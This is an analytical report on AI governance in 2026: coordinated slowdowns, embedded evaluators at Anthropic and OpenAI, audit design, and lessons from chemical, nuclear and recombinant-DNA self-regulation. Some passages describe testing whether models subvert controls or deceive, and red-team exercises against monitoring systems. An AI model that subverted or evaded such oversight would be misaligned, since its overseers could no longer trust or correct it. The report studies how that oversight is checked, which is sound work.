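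Altman's view that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption is right for some measures. Any company can set and publish its own limit, and common testing standards are much easier to defend in court than a common ceiling. Kaplan, perhaps deliberately, describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could "individually" use. The more a limit depends on each company being assured that the others will keep it, the more it resembles an agreement the law forbids.

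### Companies about to sell shares

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing share sales that could break records. Investors will pay more for a company they expect to grow quickly, so a chief executive who promises to slow down may raise less money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion in the same season that Amodei called for restraint.

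OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which spares it some investor pressure for now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors coordination, because a company that slows down along with its rivals need not fall behind them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits, but disappointed investors can still sell their shares.

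Going public could help with detection, though. A company selling shares is liable for misleading statements about its business. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

### The pace since September

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and staff at both organizations were significantly uncertain about how to read it. If the estimate is right, Anthropic could halve its pace and still move about as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, when few people thought AI was developing slowly.

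Kaplan's published charts end with three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心 points out that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November, and Pachocki says the company's pretraining accelerated steeply during 2026. Withholding a model from customers gives a company time to test it, but does less to address Amodei's first worry, because the company can still use the model to help build the next one.

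Anthropic hasn't broken a promise here. Amodei committed it to bringing in embedded evaluators, which it has done, but not to slowing down alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to shift if developers coordinated, which suggests that they haven't shifted much yet.

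The best evidence that any developer has slowed down is that OpenAI paused training in August and September. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI paused because of its own models' behaviour, and it released a new frontier model in November.

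### Sincere request or a move by the leaders

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects that Anthropic is winning the race, so Amodei, its chief executive, is the wrong person to decide how fast all developers should move.

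Some of what the companies did is hard to explain as a ploy. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's loss figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood, and Kaplan responded in kind. Anthropic asked for a law that would let officials block its own models. But an established company can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than a newcomer can, and a company risks little by calling for a joint slowdown if it expects nobody to agree.

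The form of the limit affects who gains. Suppose one developer is at 100 on some scale of capability and another is at 90. Under a speed limit of 5 points a year, they would reach 110 and 100 after two years, and the leader would still be 10 points ahead. A ceiling of 105 would stop the leader first and let the other catch up. Amodei has asked for limits on the rate of progress, while Pachocki wants thresholds at which everyone waits. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead, each company has proposed the kind of limit that suits it better. Both may be sincere, but they will have to agree on the kind of limit before they can agree on a number.

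## Whether outsiders can check that promises are kept

Even if rival developers agree on a numerical limit, none of them will want to take the others' word that they have stayed below it. Customers and legislators also have only the developers' word for most of the industry's promises. Companies choose what they publish, so scoring them on it helps only up to a point, and someone from outside also has to inspect them directly.

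An outsider can check a promise properly only if four conditions hold:

- The claim is precise enough to test. "We monitor our AI agents" is almost impossible to disprove. "We log every action our agents take, and a person sees each alert within an hour" could turn out to be false.
- The evaluator can see the evidence, including whatever the company would rather not show.
- The company can't dismiss or silence the evaluator over an unwelcome finding.
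- Someone with power over the company acts on the result.

Access used to be the most obvious problem, since outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many promises also concern a company's procedures, such as how it monitors its own agents, and nobody can test those by questioning a finished model.

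### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, though they get less access and more limited rights to publish.

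The best test of the relationship so far concerns Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling would have reached the early warning threshold in its own policy. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

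METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

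The public sentence wasn't false if the central estimate was right, but Anthropic had rounded an uncertain number in the reassuring direction, and readers of the public version could not have known that. METR caught it because the claim contained a number and because METR could compare the two versions. METR published its review about twelve weeks after the report, roughly one cycle of major releases. If rivals learned of a broken promise that quickly, they could still retaliate in time to matter.

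METR could not make Anthropic act on the finding. Anthropic did announce five days later that it had met the threshold, but it gave its expectations of future models as the reason. It had also responded to an earlier METR review, the May assessment of the February risk report. For that review, METR saw five passages withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards. However, correcting a document takes little effort, and METR has yet to publish a finding that Anthropic could act on only by delaying a model.

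METR's companion report on the pace of Anthropic's research is much harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could only publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement in settling on about two.

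METR also had less access for that report than the October announcement might suggest. It put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR did most of this work before the announcement, so the six evaluators may see more in future.

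### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September too. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower, and each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
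- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, should follow.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

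Apollo's four claims are far more precise than most of companies' public promises, and an evaluator could show that any of them is wrong. The restrictions are mostly on access and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before a report comes out. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) don't let OpenAI ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

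Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's conditions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. But it will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

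NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) collects the main criticisms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive, which would probably discourage an engineer from reporting, for example, that a monitor had been off for a week.

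OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce has an understanding with OpenAI that a broader assessment will follow in early 2027. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but it isn't what Altman promised. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily and with credible partners, but thinks it falls short of the September pledge.

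OpenAI's terms look strong on one point. Its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold up a release, will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and the public will have to trust that it reads the report carefully.

| | Claim to test | Evidence available | What the company can keep out of a report | Who can act |
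|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Statements in risk reports, some with numbers | Internal tools, data and interviews | Non-public information | Anthropic, under public pressure |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data and staff | Confidential details; staff statements that nobody has confirmed | OpenAI, under public pressure |
| OpenAI and Transluce | That OpenAI's tests catch bad behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | A committee of OpenAI's board |
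| White House accord | That internal controls work | Not specified | Everything, since nobody has to publish | A committee of each company's board |

In every row, the company chose the evaluator and can decline to invite it back.

### What an auditor under the accord would have to do

The 2026 White House accord requires an external auditor or evaluator as one of its four layers of oversight, and its signatories are supposed to hire one by the end of December. The accord describes the job in very general terms.

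Suppose a company tells its auditor that it monitors all of its AI agents during training. The auditor needs a complete list of training runs, because a company that picks the sample can leave out unmonitored runs. The auditor then picks runs at random from the list and checks each one for monitoring logs. If 1% of runs were unmonitored, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance.

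Complete logs would show only that the monitors were on. Accountants distinguish between a control that looks sensible on paper and one that works in practice. To establish that the monitors work in practice, the auditor would have to plant some misbehaviour, see whether the monitors flag it, and check what staff did about past alerts. The auditor would also have to repeat these checks, since a developer may rebuild its systems several times a year.

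Evaluators have already done the hardest part of outside checking at two of the signatories. METR's *Updates* list a three-week exercise in March in which a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. They also list a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which one person from METR worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. If one or two people can find vulnerabilities in three weeks, an auditor who finds none at a frontier developer probably hasn't searched thoroughly.

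The accord doesn't require anything so thorough. Desai, whose firm sells audits of this kind, objects that it leaves open who is qualified, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfil its commitment under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which shows how little the commitment demands.

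Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. Accountants and security auditors have worked under similar rules for decades. She also wants standards that smaller developers can afford, and argues that technical evaluators and professional auditors each lack some of the other's skills. The American accountants' institute recently began offering a joint product that combines a conventional security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

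Many others have proposed rules for evaluators. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance. It was written for the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and civil society together over human rights and helped organise one of the letters. Two of the letters are specifically about outside evaluation. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* with more than 200 signatures, asking for conditions that authorities would increasingly codify and enforce. In October, researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations published *Trust Needs Evidence*, which has 141 signatures and puts more weight on making results comparable between countries.

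Pielemeier found that all four letters treat independent oversight as essential and that three want shared standards. But few people had signed more than one letter, and he sees a critical lack of coordination among the groups. This lets companies choose whichever standard suits them. The Evaluator Forum has at least produced a standard, AEF-1, for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI.

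A fifth letter, the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), came out two days after the accord and was addressed to the people building AI. Unlike Pielemeier, who compares what different groups want, the Board can offer itself as an example. Meta created it to review decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust so that Meta can't simply cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes. The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. An AI evaluator with the same powers could overrule a company on a particular release but not on its safety framework.

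### Who pays the evaluator

Companies pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of 2 a year from a client and hopes to keep it for ten more years. If a damning report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, issuing it costs the firm an average of 8, or 40% of the 20 it hoped to earn. If keeping quiet carries a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost 50, the average cost is only 5. An inspector who doubles the chance of exposure raises that cost to 10, and the firm then does better by reporting honestly.

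After Enron, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but it created public inspectors and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The accord has no such ban.

An experiment also provides some evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, India, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed how a randomly chosen group of factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Instead of choosing and paying an auditor, these factories were assigned one at random, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, they couldn't isolate the effect of payment. No AI developer has yet accepted any of these changes.

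METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It relies mainly on donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't seem to need a developer's fees. However, it does accept large amounts of free computing from AI companies, as tokens for their models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. The free tokens are worth millions of dollars, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has about 35 staff, which makes it tiny next to Anthropic. Gyges doubts that METR's people would meet the independence rules that bind accountants, and adds that Anthropic can remove them, whereas a bank can't remove its examiner.

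The comparison with bank examiners is indeed far too generous to Anthropic. But METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's risk report seven weeks after Gyges wrote, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. The harder problem is that METR's research depends on access that only developers can give, and donations can't fix that. METR also devised the general approach that many companies, including Anthropic, built their safety frameworks on. Desai would want scrutiny of any auditor who had helped design the controls under review.

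Some of the other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles a contractor's, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An accountant in a similar position would have to disclose the relationship and perhaps refuse the job, though these ties don't mean that the evaluators' findings will be wrong.

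### Reasons for secrecy

Companies give three main reasons for restricting what evaluators publish: criminals or hostile states could use some of the information, some of it is a trade secret, and some could help rivals build dangerous models sooner. All three concerns are genuine. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename.

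Restricted reporting deals with the security worry fairly well. The public needs to know whether an evaluator could get past the security measures protecting a company's model weights, but not how. The worry about rivals is harder to address, because evidence that a company has found a way to speed up its research is both the most alarming thing an evaluator could publish and the most useful to a competitor. Even a company that redacts in good faith will therefore remove the most where the public has the most reason for concern. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier risk assessment of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

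In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on its research. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the redacted material. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

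Financial auditing partly solves this problem. Auditors keep their working papers private, but public inspectors can read them and punish an auditor whose opinion the papers don't support. Similarly, a government body that already handles sensitive information about models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could read METR's full report and tell MPs whether the evidence supports it. MPs still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would no longer depend entirely on an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen. Companies could also agree to release redacted passages after a year or so, because trade secrets in this industry quickly become much less useful to rivals.

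## What self-regulation achieved in other dangerous industries

AI developers are not the first to promise restraint in a field where an accident could kill strangers. Chemical makers and nuclear operators set up schemes to police themselves after disasters, and molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, before anything had gone wrong. The results varied widely, so they are a useful test of the conditions that game theory suggests for keeping promises: few parties, visible breaches, a severe penalty, and an expectation of dealing with each other for a long time.

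### Chemical makers after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans held the disaster against the whole chemical industry. The share with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

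*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to the transport of chemicals, but set no targets for emissions. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could in principle achieve by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors can punish each other.

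The government collected the data that researchers needed to judge the programme, though it didn't enforce it. Since 1987, US plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Ten years of these reports gave King and Lenox data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

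Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in a year's improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That test was weak because few firms joined or left the programme. The data are better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm.

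The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. But after 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

### Why poor performers joined

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme that can't exclude poor performers attracts them because they gain the most from its good reputation.

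Suppose membership costs every company 2 a year in dues and paperwork. A clean company gains only 1 from belonging, since it has little to hide, while a dirty one gains 5 because neighbours and regulators give it the benefit of the doubt, so only the dirty company joins. If the association could make members clean up, which would cost the dirty company 6 and the clean one nothing, the dirty company would stay out. Membership would then show that a company was careful, and might become worth more than 2 to the clean one.

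Responsible Care's membership wasn't this lopsided, because large and well-known companies also joined to protect their reputations. But adverse selection makes the programme hard to judge, since its members might have done worse than other companies even without it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with this problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons for a firm to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal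 to nearly four years of cuts.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier draft of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its tests and an increase of 7–9% in several others. But neither version found that members cut pollution faster, and neither did King and Lenox's work.

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Companies have strong reasons to prevent explosions, which kill their workers and wreck their equipment, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. The programme may have worked best where companies already wanted to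 improve and needed to learn how.

### What outside certification changed

Critics tested the programme's openness long before the association brought in outside checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) recounts that in 1992 a campaign group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Only about a tenth of the plants answered all nine. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

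In 2002 the association approved outside certification, which became compulsory in 2005 and which members had to renew every three years. The industry responded to Lenox's research in autumn 2002 by pointing to its new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Certification doesn't seem to have worked, though it was a sensible remedy. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. They also found that membership itself did not significantly reduce accidents between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught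 up.

One likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for reducing emissions without reducing them much. Outside checks have done better elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which plants polluted less after being certified to international management standards. Still, the auditors that AI developers are hiring under the 2026 White House accord will also mainly check internal controls, so the chemical industry's experience is a reason to doubt that these audits will achieve much.

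### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in an accident that centred on a valve failure. Similar failures had occurred eleven times before, according to *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012), but operators had not shared what they learned across the industry. A presidential commission called for stricter government standards and told the industry to set and enforce its own as well. That December, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

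The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO closely because it wanted the oil industry to create something similar. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO's system worked like this:

1. INPO inspects every site once every two years. About two-thirds of the 20 or so inspectors are on loan from the industry, and the visiting peers can't come from the utility under inspection. They spend two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant.
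2. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10–15% get a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.
3. Once a year, INPO's president meets the 26 chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot.
4. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can see the grades and charges well-rated plants lower premiums. It would probably stop insuring a utility that left INPO.
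5. If INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order the plant to close.

The public never sees the grades. Blandford and May think this privacy lets inspectors criticise freely, though it also means people living near a plant can't find out whether it got a 4.

Utilities had good reasons to accept such intrusive inspections. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard history of the scheme, takes its title from the idea that one operator's accident could ruin all the others. An executive told Claims Journal (2010), "The industry knows we sink or swim together." By law, every operator also has to help pay if a major accident at someone else's plant costs more than that plant's private insurance covers, as Reddy explains in a blog post on AI insurance.

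Peer pressure alone wasn't always enough. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly stern letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but its warnings failed for more than two years, until the regulator, the NRC, ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs, and the episode made INPO's reputation.

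### How much credit INPO deserves

US nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned shutdowns are a reasonable warning sign of safety problems, though a plant that rarely breaks down is not necessarily safe.

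It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility with a reactor joined, so researchers could not compare members with nonmembers, as they could with Responsible Care in the chemical industry. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident, and operators gained experience. Much of the increase in output came after 1990, when some states opened their electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and the consolidation of ownership to a 10% improvement in reactors' operating performance.

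INPO probably deserves most credit for work nobody else was doing, such as spreading lessons between plants and making chief executives answer to their peers. The oil spill commission concludes only that INPO "does appear to have helped", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

INPO also failed to catch a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. In places, only three-eighths of an inch of steel lining still held in the coolant. Prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence from the regulator. Blandford and May call the incident a management failure by the owner, the NRC and INPO. So even a scheme with peer inspectors, an insurer with a financial stake and a powerful regulator can miss a serious danger if the people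 running a plant conceal it.

### Biologists and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a human gut bacterium after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria.

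The pause had no inspectors and no formal penalty, yet nobody has documented a breach. It ended in February 1975 at a conference in Asilomar, California, where about 140 scientists agreed to replace it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The scientists also agreed that some experiments should still not go ahead.

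Compliance was fairly easy. The pause lasted seven months and left biologists with plenty of other work. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the people running them knew each other, reviewed each other's papers and judged each other's grant applications. A scientist who went ahead might have struggled to publish the result, and so lost the benefit of getting it first. Most of the money came from governments and charities, so there was no pressure from shareholders to avoid a delay.

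The norms soon became binding on most of these scientists. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. Grant holders had to follow them, and a university could lose its funding for a breach. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his NIH grants after he gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment using recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval.

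The guidelines didn't bind private companies. Genentech, founded in April 1976, was racing university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory to find a secure enough facility. Genentech and its partners won by building the gene chemically, which avoided the strictest precautions. Their method was legal and arguably safer, but the race suggests how difficult a purely voluntary pause would have been if scientists had attempted it a few years later.

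Nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism, but the pause may have contributed little to that. Scientists came to think that most of these experiments were much less dangerous than they had feared, and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978.

### Sanctions, shared fate and the state

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | DNA pause and NIH guidelines | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
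| Participants | 130–160 of about 1,500 firms | Every utility with a reactor | A small group of laboratories | Six AI companies |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | INPO staff and other utilities | Colleagues; later, university committees | Auditors the companies hire |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Loss of standing; later, loss of grants | None specified |
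| State's role | Ordinary pollution laws | A regulator that can close plants | Main source of money | A task force with no new legal powers |
| Result | No faster cuts in emissions; probably fewer accidents early on | Large improvement, partly due to INPO | No known breach of the pause | Too early to tell |

Chemical companies also depended on one another's safety, since the Bhopal disaster damaged all their reputations. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing public perceptions instead of fixing the underlying problem. Advertising can't protect a nuclear utility from the bills and possible closure that would follow a meltdown.

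Having few members helps self-regulation, but it isn't enough. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let a handful of large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. There were even fewer of these banks than nuclear utilities, and the banks' fates proved to be closely linked. Yet the commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks including Bear Stearns had badly misjudged their mortgage investments.

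In the more successful schemes, someone outside the group could impose a serious loss. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and NIH's control of grants had a similar effect. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* presents King's later view that effective programmes have clear and impartial checks, and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. Three cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most, especially since INPO had nearly all of them. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that outside checks do little when no one punishes a poor result.

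### How far AI developers resemble nuclear operators

Nuclear power is a popular model for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who compare the domestic safety rules of the two fields are quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and argues that voluntary initiatives can make good use of companies' expertise. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that few companies build it, they know more about the technology than their government does, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all.

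The greatest difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. When INPO began, most utilities had a regional monopoly and could recover approved safety costs from their customers. AI developers compete for the same customers. Suppose an accident at one company costs each of the others $10 million through new rules and lost public trust. A utility in another state would gain no customers from the accident, so it would pay up to $10 million to prevent it. An AI developer that gained customers worth $7 million would lose only $3 million overall, so it would have much less reason to help a careless rival improve.

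INPO's later history somewhat weakens this objection, because INPO survived when many of its members began selling electricity in competitive markets. By then, though, it had held authority for about two decades, and even competing utilities weren't trying to make each other's reactors obsolete.

Peer inspection would also be harder in AI. An engineer from Anthropic who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn things that OpenAI wants to keep from its rivals. The oil spill commission expected similar trouble with trade secrets on drilling rigs, where technology varies more than in nuclear plants. AI technology also changes far faster, and a frontier developer might make eight rounds of major releases in the two years between INPO's inspections.

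Developers could still copy the meeting of chief executives. An independent evaluator could grade each company's safeguards and privately share the grades with the leaders of all six signatories. This would put personal pressure on the leader of the worst performer without disclosing how anyone trains a model. But no insurer would adjust premiums afterwards, since some insurers are trying to exclude AI altogether, and no regulator would have the NRC's power to shut down a facility.

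Brokers may be a closer match, because they compete fiercely with each other. The planned AI standards body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US regulator for brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is private, but US law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. According to Lawfare, the Frontier Model Forum lacks mandatory membership, statutory authority and government oversight.

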